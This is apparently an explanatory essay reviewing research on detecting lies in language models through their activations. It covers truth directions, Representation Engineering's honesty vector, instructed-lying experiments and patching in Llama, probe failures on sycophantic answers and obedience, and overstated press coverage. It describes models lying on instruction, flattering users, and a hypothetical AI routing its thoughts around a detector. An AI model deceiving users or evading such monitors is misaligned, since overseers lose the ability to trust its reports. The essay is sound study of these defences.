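| Likely text, difference of means | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Shifting the model's activations along the best direction changed its average response to true statements from a 77% probability of TRUE to an 89% probability of FALSE. This direction came from sentences about cities, yet it reversed the model's judgement of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Applying the shift to other statements in the prompt had no effect, so it did not simply make the model say "true" or "false" regardless of the question.

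Two details weaken the evidence that the effect is specific to truth. Marks and Tegmark described the effect of the directions from likely text as "small and inconsistent", but the best of those directions did as well as logistic regression on cities for false statements and better for true ones. Only the comparison with the other difference-of-means directions clearly favours truth over likelihood, and mainly on true statements. The shifts were also large. A multiple of 1 would move the average false statement to the average true one, but the best direction needed multiples of 15 and 9. Shifts that large may produce activations unlike those of any real sentence.

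*The Geometry of Truth* gave the strongest evidence of 2023 that a truth direction could matter to a model's answers. It reported "strong evidence that LLM representations contain a truth direction", but acknowledged uncertainty about which of its explanations was right. The original paper studied one model in detail, with checks on a smaller and a larger version, and a later revision extended the work to Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

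### Why this would not necessarily catch a lie

When Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-13B's activations from true to false, the model's verdict changed to match, as an honest model's would. A lie requires the verdict to differ from what the activations represent, and a lie detector works only if the activations still mark a statement as false while the model asserts it. The experiment did not create that situation, so its result would have been the same whether or not a lying model keeps an accurate representation of the truth.

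In an appendix defining truth, *The Geometry of Truth* excludes the "presence of deception" and statements that a model makes because someone has asked for a wrong answer. The paper also acknowledges that its data "cannot disambiguate truth from closely related potential features", such as being commonly believed or verifiable. A model could repeat a popular falsehood that it represented as false, and a detector that tracked common belief instead of truth would miss the lie. The intervention doesn't rule this out, because changing how commonly believed a statement seems to the model might also change its verdict on a Spanish word.

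A detector also needs a threshold. Marks and Tegmark studied only the direction, because many of their training sets left the best cut-off undetermined. *Social Priors* (2026) shows how much the threshold can matter even when the direction is very good. It fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 models on 200 new statements. The AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00, but with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the median rate of correct detections was only 50%.

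### One direction or many?

Researchers have not yet settled whether a single direction works for every subject. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) describes the question as "being actively studied" and transfer between datasets as challenging.

There is at least a plausible reason for a general truth direction to form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of later text. This is a small-scale example of Burns's argument about runs of wrong answers. It shows that the mechanism can work in a toy model, but not how general the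 result is in a large one.

After their TruthfulQA probe failed on other data, Liu, Chen and their colleagues looked for a general truth direction by training new probes on 41 datasets. They tested these on types of task that the training data did not include. They reported about 70% accuracy on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, compared with 65% when they asked the model directly, and 77% on Mistral-7b. Ten examples per dataset worked nearly as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. They thought a universal boundary between true and false "may indeed exist" but left it to others to test whether models use it. Error rates of 23% to 30% do not settle whether the boundary exists.

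Whether a truth direction exists may depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers concluded that some models lack a consistent truth direction, so a better probe would not help. To check that the probes weren't creating the direction themselves, they also tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, where the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. Their standard for success was lenient, since any AUC above 0.5 counted.

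Haller and colleagues found that typos and unusual word order weaken the separation between true and false statements, even on questions the model had answered correctly in the standard test. Larger Llama models showed no improvement, and there were some signs that they did worse. But the model's own true-or-false answers deteriorated faster than the probes did, so the effect of rewording may be a reason to distrust both.

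How well a probe works also depends on how difficult the statements are. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, started with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and then used statements that took more steps to check. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single facts also worked on two facts joined by "and", but it failed on claims that exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained some information about whether the statement was true, but along a different direction.

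Instructions had a similar effect. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements, the probe learned a direction almost at right angles to the one it learned without the question. This is a problem for a lie detector because a chatbot's users choose the instructions.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argued that both sides could be right. In their view, a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for a few, and some that work for only one. A probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of these, so it can miss the general direction and fail on another subject even though that direction exists.

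The researchers tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But such probes scored an AUC of about 0.55, close to guessing, on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model gave up its original answer to a science question after a user claiming expertise in the subject preferred a different one. In the second, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because these violated what the user expected.

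The second label is debatable, because a model that says something true and represents it as true isn't lying in the sense used here, whatever the user expected. But all the labels on this test were reversed, so a probe that followed the facts would have scored near zero. A score near 0.5 suggests that the request to pretend disrupted the probe's output. The failure on flattering answers is easier to interpret and more worrying, because the model had given a different answer when there was no one to please. Chat training seems to have made this failure worse. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUC for detecting flattering answers was 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after.

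Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on all of them, including both kinds of lie. They then isolated directions by finding one, removing it from the activations and searching again. The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate in every domain. After removing the shared directions, they found others that each worked in its own domain but was near chance elsewhere.

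Steering gave the opposite ranking. On factual questions, most of the specialised directions made a smaller Llama model slightly more confident in the right answer relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it slightly less confident. Testing only factual questions may have favoured the specialised directions. But if the pattern holds, the direction that is best for reading truth across subjects is not one the model relies on when it answers. Ying and colleagues suggested that general directions might be useful for monitoring but not for steering. Even for monitoring, their general probe needed examples of the lies that narrower probes missed, and they warned that new kinds of deception might still get past a broadly trained detector.

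## What did representation engineering claim about catching lies?

Earlier probes were used to classify statements as true or false, but a lie detector also needs to detect whether the model is being honest. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tried to measure honesty directly in *Representation Engineering*. They wrote that their techniques could "detect and control whether a model is lying", which Burns and colleagues had only suggested testing. But their evidence for detection was a small number of example conversations, and the paper's most prominent result, a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, came from steering the model.

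### Representations instead of circuits

The paper appeared in October 2023 and has 21 authors, several from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They presented representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model from the bottom up by tracing how individual neurons connect into circuits. Finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work. Zou and colleagues also doubted that circuits could ever explain a whole network, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers.

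Representation engineering took its approach from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between neurons and another through patterns of activity across large populations of them. Representation engineering follows the second school. Researchers look for a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies honesty, for example, without trying to explain how the model produces it.

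If a readable pattern reliably accompanies lying, a lie detector can use it without anyone knowing how the model composes a lie. But the same pattern may also accompany other things. Like Marks and Tegmark's paper, "Representation Engineering" called for more evidence than accurate prediction. It proposed also steering the model along a direction, or removing the direction to see whether performance drops. The paper tried these tests on "utility", meaning how pleasant a scenario is. Logistic regression found the direction that best predicted utility, but steering along it hardly affected the model. For honesty, the paper tested prediction and steering but not removal.

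### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues named their reading method Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), after the brain scans it loosely resembles. It has three steps.

The first step is to design a stimulus and a task. For a concept such as truthfulness, the researchers showed the model a question and an answer, followed by the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They treated honesty as a function, something the model does, so they wanted to record the model doing it. They told it to pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a dishonest person" making statements about the world, then inserted a true statement from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset as if the model had written it.

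The second step is to collect the activations. For honesty, "Representation Engineering" recorded them at each token of the statement rather than only the last, on the reasoning that a model has to be honest or dishonest at every word it produces.

The third step is to fit a linear model. Zou and colleagues subtracted the activations under one instruction from those under the other, reversed the sign of every other difference, and found the direction along which the results varied most. Burns and colleagues had used the same kind of analysis as a simple alternative to CCS. An invented example with two activations shows why the signs are reversed. Suppose four honest-minus-dishonest differences are (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), where the first number is the effect of the instruction and the second is noise. The first number never varies, so the analysis would find the direction of the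 noise, (0, 1). Reversing the second and fourth differences gives (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The first number now varies most, so the analysis finds the direction (1, 0).

They called this direction the reading vector. A token's honesty score is a weighted sum of its activations, with the vector supplying the weights, so the result is an ordinary linear probe. LAT typically needs 5 to 128 pairs. The authors described it as unsupervised, but they used labels to decide which end of the direction meant "honest", information that CCS lacks. The two instructions also work much like labels.

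Each training pair for this lie detector contained the same true sentence twice, preceded by different instructions, so the training data contained no lies.

### Honesty as distinct from truth

The paper's definitions relate more directly to lying than those in earlier probe papers. Zou and colleagues adopted the distinction between truthfulness and honesty from the 2021 report by Evans and colleagues, and complained that most evaluations could not be used to distinguish errors from lies.

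"Representation Engineering" then used the distinction to interpret three Llama 2 chat models' results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The task was to pick the one true answer from several options, and it was scored in three ways. The first took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as text. The second asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, from "very low" to "very high". The third used LAT, trained on three different sets of examples.

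| Model | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

"Representation Engineering" concluded that the low scores in the first column came largely from dishonesty, where a model "knowingly provides answers that deviate from its internal concept of truthfulness". It added that larger models might even be less honest, since only the second column's scores improve with size.

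This is a lot to infer from the table. A model can assign a high probability to a popular misconception without asserting it. OPT-6.7b also assigned a high probability to "The Earth is flat." When the researchers asked the two larger models to rate the answers, both did far better, and the 13B model's ratings were about as accurate as the reading of its activations. That leaves little that the model could be hiding. Only the 7B model shows a large gap in accuracy between its ratings and LAT's readings, and a small model may just be bad at using a seven-point scale.

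LAT identified correct answers more accurately than CCS, averaging 82% against 69% on six datasets with a version of DeBERTa. "Representation Engineering" also tested what happens when a user suggests a random answer, which matters for detecting flattery, and reported that LAT was less affected than the model's own ratings. On TruthfulQA, this wasn't true of the two smaller models when LAT read the last token, its default setting. The 7B model's LAT accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, a bigger drop than in the model's own ratings. When LAT read the token "truth" inside the word "truthfulness" instead, accuracy fell only from 52.0% to 49.2%.

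### The lie detector in action

"Representation Engineering" reports one accuracy figure for its honesty monitor. On new examples, the reading vector distinguished instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest more than 90% of the time.

That figure says how well the vector detects an instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied", when the two instructions are equally common:

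agreement = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

Here d₁ is how often the model lies under the honest instruction, and d₂ is how often it lies under the deceptive one. A model that obeys both perfectly has d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, so the two labels always agree. If it obeys the deceptive instruction only 40% of the time, they agree in 70% of cases. In the pairs that Zou and colleagues used, every statement was true, so both rates are 0 and the labels agree half the time, as they would by chance. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* inserted responses that made no relevant claim, and probes could still detect which instruction the model had received.

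Zou and colleagues also tested situations where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. They used Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a chat model, and first compared two short scenarios. In one, the model had copied a friend's homework and had to say what it would tell the teacher. It answered that it would admit to copying. In the other, it had killed a person and didn't want to get caught, and it answered that it would tell the police it had acted in self-defence. They plotted the honesty score at each layer for the first 40 tokens of each answer, and the second plot showed much more "dishonest" activity. They wrote that this suggested "the potential utility of this technique for lie detection".

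These two plots are only suggestive. One scenario is about homework and the other about killing someone, so the scores could differ for reasons unrelated to honesty. The second answer may also not be a lie. The paper describes it as a denial of killing a person, but the model admits the killing in its answer, and the prompt doesn't specify whether it was self-defence. The model was also describing what it would tell the police, and it could honestly describe a lie it would tell them.

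To build the detector, the authors reversed the sign of the honesty score and summed it over the middle 20 layers to give each token a dishonesty score. In their main example, a student who got a D− has thrown out the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model answered that it would report the D−. When asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it switched to a B+, and the detector responded more strongly. But the second answer also includes the words "This is a lie", so a reader could have spotted the lie without the detector.

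In the first answer, the model gave D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3% at the token for the grade, with most of the rest split between A and B. Sampling from these probabilities would have produced a C almost as often as a D. The researchers took this as a sign that honesty can be a matter of degree inside a model, which the final output doesn't show.

In the same answer, the model wrote that it might be tempting to lie and "say that I did better", but that honesty was important. The detector flagged those words. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that it picked up activity associated with lying as well as actual lies. Their monitor for immoral behaviour had a similar problem, responding to "use the gun" in a sentence where the model refused to use it. They thought this might mean that the indicator "does not reliably track intent, if one exists".

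"Representation Engineering" also reported that its detector responded to hallucinations, and counted this as a strength. It might be one in a general warning system, but by the paper's own definitions a sincere hallucination is an error and not a lie, so a detector of dishonesty should not respond to it.

The paper gives more examples in an appendix, but it has no set of labelled lies, no threshold and no false-alarm rate. It leaves a comprehensive evaluation "to future research".

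### Where the 18.1 points came from

Zou and colleagues also claimed that they could control a model's honesty. When they asked the model for a fact about the world, its answer was that Mount Everest was the highest mountain. When they subtracted the honesty vector from its activations, its answer was that the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the vector made a model give the right answer even when it had been told to lie. They reported success "in all cases" but did not say how many they had tried.

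They measured the effect properly on TruthfulQA, using the score for the most probable answer.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Small trained adapter | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The 18.1-point difference, between 35.9% and 54.0%, comes from the contrast vector, which works differently from the lie detector. For each question, the researchers also ran the model with the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then added a quarter of that difference to the model's activations at every third layer from the tenth onwards. This more than tripled the computation required. The adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to imitate the same shift, avoided most of the added computation.

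The reading vector, the method in the table most similar to the lie detector, raised the score by only 6.5 points on the 13B model and 3.1 on the 7B. So the headline result is good evidence that steering can change which answers a model prefers, but it has little bearing on whether the monitor can spot a lie. The result is also less dramatic when compared with the earlier table, where asking the 13B model to rate the answers had already raised its score to 50.3% without any access to its activations.

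The 18.1-point gain appears in the introduction directly before the claim about detecting lies, so a quick reader could easily take the gain as support for that claim.

### How confident were the authors?

*Representation Engineering* makes both bold and modest statements, often about the same thing. The introduction contrasts its approach with mechanistic interpretability, whose long-term goal is to understand networks well enough to make them safer. It says many aspects of this goal "can be addressed today" through representation engineering. The same paragraph calls the work "an early step", and the abstract offers only "baselines and an initial analysis".

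| Wording | Where | What supported it |
|---|---|---|
| "detect and control whether a model is lying" | Introduction | Example conversations for detection; examples and TruthfulQA scores for control |
| "potential utility of this technique for lie detection" | Honesty chapter | Two plotted answers |
| "we now have traction on deceptive alignment" | Appendix on long-term impact | No test on a deceptively aligned model |

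The boldest claim concerns deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. In an appendix answering a standard list of questions about how research affects the risk of human extinction, the authors said that representation engineering makes this failure less likely. They called it historically "the most intractable" specific way for an AI to go rogue. But the models that lied in their honesty experiments were chat models acting out a prompt. None had been hiding a goal from its developers, so it was still unknown whether the monitor would work on a model that was.

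The same appendix includes a caveat, rare in technical papers, about how the work might do harm. People may "become less concerned about deceptive alignment", which could encourage companies or countries to race. The appendix recommends continuing work on the problem while paying more attention to other risks, such as competitive pressure. It is doubtful that the evidence justified moving attention elsewhere. *Representation Engineering* presented a promising way to look for dishonesty and some examples in which the method behaved roughly as hoped. That is an "early step", as the paper says, but "addressed today" is an overstatement, at least for lying.

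### Models told to lie

In November, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), who had helped write the paper, published *Localizing Lying in Llama*, a narrower and more careful experiment. They instructed Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to lie about simple statements and looked for where in the network the lying happened.

"Representation Engineering" first filtered Azaria and Mitchell's statements, keeping only those that the much smaller 7-billion-parameter version of the model judged correctly with a probability above 85%. If the large model then got one of these statements wrong, it probably wasn't for lack of knowledge.

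Getting the model to lie was harder than the researchers expected. Most of their prompts were variations on telling it to deceive, and one told it to answer "True" if the statement was false and vice versa. With that last prompt, the model was still 81% to 91% accurate on scientific facts. Other prompts made it answer "False" to nearly everything, because it tended to put filler words before "True". The researchers solved this by writing the start of the answer themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With the best prompts, the model was right less than 5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so a model has to work out the truth and then reverse it to be wrong this reliably.

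They next trained linear probes on individual attention heads to predict whether a statement was true, using activations from the honest prompt, and tested them on activations from the lying prompt. Some probes in the early-middle layers were about 90% accurate on the lying prompt. After roughly layer 23 of 80, the accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10%.

An accuracy of 10% means that a probe usually labels true statements false and false statements true. Suppose the statement is true and the lying model is about to answer "False". A probe from an earlier layer still labels the statement true, so comparing that label with the answer would expose the lie. A probe from a later layer labels it false, so the same comparison would miss the lie. Marks and Tegmark had not created this situation in their steering experiment. It supports the idea that a lying model can keep an accurate representation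 of the truth, but whether a probe exposes the lie depends heavily on the layer.

To check that the layers around the reversal mattered, Campbell and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a statement with the honest prompt, then copied some of the activations into the lying run. Patching all heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy in the lying run from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time, on 50 scientific facts, and found that only 46 heads, or 0.9% of those in the model, made any difference. Patching just those 46 gave the results below.

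| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% |

With a simpler lying prompt and a different opening for the answer, the same 46 heads did much better, restoring accuracy to between 89% and 99% on every topic. The heads were chosen using only 50 statements and one prompt, so it is impressive that they carried over to others. But the paper's claim that such interventions "can fully correct the misalignment" is true of only some combinations. The patch also needs an honest run on the same statement, and may simply be carrying over the honest answer. A developer couldn't use it on a model whose honest behaviour they don't already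 have.

The paper did not claim to provide a detector. It called its setting "a toy scenario" because real lies are longer than one word and serve some purpose, such as selling a product. It also left open what was reversing around layer 23. This could be the model's representation of truth or of its intention, or something to do with the coming answer, though the choice between "True" and "False" was made largely in later layers, mostly 45 to 75.

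### What else sets off the detector?

*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* (Levy, 2024) tested whether the honesty monitor also responds to things other than lies, which would limit its usefulness. Levy rebuilt the monitor and tried it on everyday chatbot requests. The main experiments used Mistral-7B, a small open model. Levy kept the original training pairs and the method for finding the direction, but combined the layers using learned weights instead of averaging them.

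The detector did very well on requests for facts and lies. It scored tokens from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest). About three-quarters of the tokens in the lies scored below 0.1, and about three-quarters of those in the facts scored above 0.8. Two of the "lies" scored as honest throughout. In one, the model had ignored the instruction to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works and praised him accurately. The detector also responded when the model invented the ingredients of a nonexistent "Grinmoss Potion".

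But it responded to a good deal else:

- short stories and other fiction that a user had asked for
- correct computer code, such as a program to print "do as i say" ten times, though much less to one that printed the standard phrase "hello world"
- correct arithmetic about spending 3 of 10 "qubiots", an invented currency
- accurate descriptions of common misconceptions
- the answer "No" to the question "Do you like dogs?", but not the answer "Yes"
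- the statement that the model has no personal preferences

Levy suggested that the detector responded whenever the model did something other than recall a familiar fact. That would explain why it rated "hello world" as honest but not "do as i say". It would also fit the training data, in which the honest examples were all plain facts, but it doesn't obviously explain the detector's reaction to "No".

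Adding examples helped only a little. Levy retrained the detector on pairs of stories and lies, with the stories labelled as honest. The original way of finding the direction failed, probably because stories and lies differ in so many other ways that the method couldn't isolate honesty. A detector trained with logistic regression ignored fiction and still caught lies, but it also still flagged correct code and reasoning. A developer might therefore have to collect harmless examples of every kind of task, and the detector could still fail on a new one.

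The results also depended on the model.

| Text | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini | Wizard-Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested lies | Flagged | Flagged, once the model agreed to lie | Flagged |
| Invented answers to unanswerable questions | Flagged | Not flagged | Scored like true answers |
| Fiction | Flagged | Mostly not flagged | Scored somewhat worse than factual writing |
| Correct code and reasoning | Often flagged | Mostly not flagged | Often flagged |

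Phi-3's detector looks like the best of the three, but it may only detect requests for lies. It did not signal a lie even when the model's reasoning was wrong.

These were small tests, and Levy judged many of them by looking at plots of the scores. The post also notes that the Center for AI Safety never presented its detector as a finished product, and that the original paper had reported some of the same problems. But the false alarms on ordinary code and arithmetic were new, and they would make a monitor unusable in practice. Researchers still kept using the instruction pairs. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes a later probe trained on them that worked surprisingly well on strategic deception but sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

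*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* rebuilt the probe on Llama 3.3 70B and had the model play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The probe separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUC of 0.92. When both answers followed the same instruction to play the character, so the probe could not rely on a difference in instructions, the AUC was still 0.82. This is better than Levy's results might suggest.

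The researchers then looked for weaknesses by making truth conflict with something else. In one test, a scoring rule in the prompt made wrong answers more likely by rewarding them, and the AUC fell to 0.59. In another, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and an incorrect one was in square brackets. The AUC was 0.07, so the probe almost always rated the wrong answer as more honest.

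One possible reason is that the original training pairs did not separate honesty from obedience. A true statement follows the instruction to be honest and breaks the instruction to be dishonest, so the honest examples were also the obedient ones throughout the training data. Ying and colleagues' test with reversed labels used the same request to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on that test had an AUC of 0.28 on plain facts, meaning that it mostly mistook truths for falsehoods.

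For its own probe, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* included examples much like the original ones, in which a true answer follows an instruction to answer falsely, but labelled those answers as true. This probe scored 1.00 on the bracket test and 0.98 on the characters' answers.

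## How did the press and commentators describe the results?

Burns and colleagues called lie detection a future stress test for their method, and Zou and colleagues called it a potential use of theirs. People describing this work to a wider audience often said that researchers could already do it. Reporters were only partly responsible, since some of the strongest wording came from researchers speaking to the public.

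### A lie-detector test in a lecture

Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas at Austin computer scientist on leave at OpenAI to work on AI safety, made the lie-detector comparison before Burns's paper came out in December 2022. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he suggested giving neural networks "the AI version of a lie-detector test". He said that if a network had decided to lie in pursuit of its goals, researchers might uncover the plan by looking at its inner layers. He then praised "really spectacular new work" by Burns's group, which he said had "experimentally demonstrated pretty much exactly what I just said". He posted the transcript on 28 November, according to his blog's *Archive for November, 2022*.

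The experiment he then described was much narrower, and he simplified it. In his account, someone shows GPT false answers until it works out that it is playing a game and gives more false answers itself. Its inner layers still represent the true answer, "which then gets overridden once you get to the output layer". But the misleading examples did not lower the accuracy of GPT-J, the only GPT-style model in the paper. Burns and colleagues succeeded with UnifiedQA, using activations recorded while it wasn't writing an answer.

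Aaronson added two caveats. He said he knew of no principled reason why the method had to work, so "we don't know if it will generalize". He also said that the network might represent only "what was regarded as true in the training data", which is close to Burns's guess about current models. Both are good points, but his audience could not have learned from them that the models in the experiment had no goals and had not decided to lie.

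### The headline and the article

A few months later, the online magazine Freethink profiled Burns in *A new AI lie detector reveals their "inner thoughts"*. The article probably dates from March or April 2023, since it mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, and refers to a May conference as upcoming. Under the headline, Freethink wrote that, according to researchers, the detector could even work on "systems that are smarter than humans".

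The quoted words come from Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI. He described the method as a way of "determining what language models truly believe about the world", and said that it "could apply" to systems smarter than humans because it can work when people don't know the truth. The headline writer kept his "could" but described the method as a lie detector, which Leike had not done.

Leike also described the results more confidently than Burns did. Burns had written in his companion post that the paper did not show that the method works when people don't know the answers, or that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense.

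Freethink's article was more careful than its headline. It explained that the method works only if a model evaluates whether its input is true, and that nobody knew exactly when this happens. It repeated Aaronson's caveat about training data and quoted MIT researcher Anna Ivanova, who expected models to learn the consensus on the internet. That consensus is more reliable on whether cats are mammals than on conspiracy theories.

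Near the end of its article, Freethink reported that Burns and his co-authors had not tested whether the method could detect active lies, "only because" researchers had yet to develop a standardised test. The word "only" is misleading, because the authors also expected that the method might need changes first. A reader could easily conclude that the detector was finished and lacked only a test.

The article's account of the results has similar problems. It omits the average accuracy, which was 71%, and mentions only "relatively high rates". It reports that misleading questions "did indeed steer the models wrong", by up to 9.5% in one case, but didn't affect CCS. That case was UnifiedQA, the only model the questions clearly misled.

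Burns gave Freethink a simpler argument than the one in his post. He said any other cluster of information in a model would probably correspond to "something random", such as whether a text is positive or negative, and so would not satisfy the consistency rule. In the post, he had worried about a feature that would satisfy it, namely what a human would say.

Aaronson imagined how a product might use the method. A user would ask ChatGPT a question while a probe read the model's activations. If the probe's answer differed from ChatGPT's, a pop-up would appear: "Warning, our internal lie detector has set off an alarm!"

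With the accuracy reported in 2022, however, the pop-up would appear constantly. Suppose an honest model answers 90% of two-choice questions correctly, the probe gets 71% right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.71 ≈ 0.33

The user would see a warning on a third of the answers, even though the model never lied. A real model and its probe would probably share some mistakes, which would reduce false alarms, but the warnings would still be hard to take seriously.

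Leike and Aaronson both worked at OpenAI, which hired Burns after the paper came out. Freethink disclosed this, and reported that Burns had turned down Leike's offer until OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appealed to him personally. People outside OpenAI also praised the paper. Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, wished he had been able to cite it in his own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, called it "very dignified work". This may be fainter praise than it sounds, because Yudkowsky was known for urging people to "die with dignity" by working on the problem even if they were likely to fail.

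More than three years after Freethink announced a new lie detector, EleutherAI still called AI lie detection "a very new field of research". It was writing about a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams competed to build the best detector.

### A reason for optimism?

By mid-2023, Aaronson had cited the result in a podcast discussion with Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about whether AI would destroy humanity. He told them that the Berkeley group had "effectively showed how to apply a lie-detector test to a language model", according to the transcript he posted in *Will AI Destroy Us?*

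In the November lecture, Aaronson had said that the researchers prompted a model with false answers. He now said that the model "was trained to lie". Burns and colleagues had not trained any model to lie, and the difference matters because a model trained to lie would be much more like the systems people worry about. Aaronson kept his caveat about training data but dropped the one about generalisation.

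He then suggested that similar techniques might help with deceptive alignment, saying "you could imagine" trying this. Yudkowsky didn't question the experiment. He predicted that a good enough detector would go off if an AI was planning to kill people, unless the AI could "figure out where the lie detector is and route its thoughts around it", and then asked, "Now what?"

Aaronson answered that the world needs "legible warning bells", because a clear experiment would make it easier to agree that a system was too dangerous to release. Yudkowsky expected developers to continue anyway, "because otherwise China will get ahead". They disagreed mostly about what people would do with a working lie detector, and neither asked how close the Berkeley method was to being one.

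Aaronson said he had become more optimistic about alignment while Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic. Aaronson's main reason was that researchers could now run experiments on powerful models, such as the one with the probe. He also mentioned methods for marking AI-generated text and tests of whether a model can copy itself or deceive people. This argument doesn't depend on the probe catching lies, since researchers would also learn from an experiment in which it failed. Yudkowsky accepted that progress was possible but doubted there would be enough in time. Marcus wanted more work on transparency, but considered language models "too much of a black box" and thought the answer to alignment would come from other kinds of AI.

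### "Internal surveillance"

Yudkowsky had opened the discussion by describing AIs as "giant inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers that nobody can decode". That October, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, used the same image when he announced the paper on Twitter. He wrote that AI models "are not just black boxes or giant inscrutable matrices" and that he and his co-authors had found interpretable representations inside them, which they controlled to influence, among other things, "whether a LLM lies". He was therefore claiming control over lying, and the paper had better evidence for that than for detecting lies.

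He made stronger claims in an interview that week. Fox News' *Researchers shed light on how to read, control AI systems' minds* quotes him as saying the research offers ways to "read the inner thoughts of AIs" and so "detect when they are lying". He also compared the work to "internal surveillance" and spoke of "ensuring" that AI systems do not try to deceive people.

The paper has a handful of example conversations, which don't support "ensuring". Hendrycks told Fox News that the work was "a key step towards providing tools", which is closer to the paper's description. But the story has no caveats about accuracy or false alarms, and no comment from a researcher outside the project. Fox attributed the claims to the center and to Hendrycks, so a careful reader could tell who was making them but would have had no reason to doubt them.

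### Are hallucinating models lying?

Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten reached many readers interested in AI safety, wrote in *The Road To Honest AI* (January 2024) that the honesty vector from *Representation Engineering* could serve as "a makeshift lie detector". He was "impressed and encouraged" by the paper, and explained its method with two invented prompts, one asking the model to name the capital of France truthfully and the other asking it to lie. Comparing the model's activations on the two prompts reveals a pattern that accompanies lying.

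Although Alexander labelled this a toy example, his readers would have thought that the researchers had trained the detector on lies. The model tells a lie in one half of each pair in his version, but both halves of each pair in the real training data contained the same true sentence.

He also concluded that models are deliberately lying when they invent facts, which would be remarkable if true. He had previously considered this a philosophical question, but thought researchers could now check by looking at the honesty vector. "Turns out they're lying", he wrote. His evidence was that the signal for honesty falls whenever a model hallucinates.

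This follows only if dishonesty alone lowers the signal. If invention or uncertainty also lowers it, a model that is wrong without being dishonest would produce the same reading. Levy's later tests gave some support to this second explanation, because a similar detector flagged fiction that users had requested and even correct computer code. Zou and colleagues had already presented their detector's response to hallucinations as a strength, but Alexander went further by treating an ambiguous signal as a finding about what models intend.

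Stephen Casper had warned against this kind of reasoning a month earlier, on 9 December 2023, when he presented the study in which Liu and colleagues had compared probes with models' outputs. He said "we need to be very cautious" when people talk about deception or hidden knowledge in language models.

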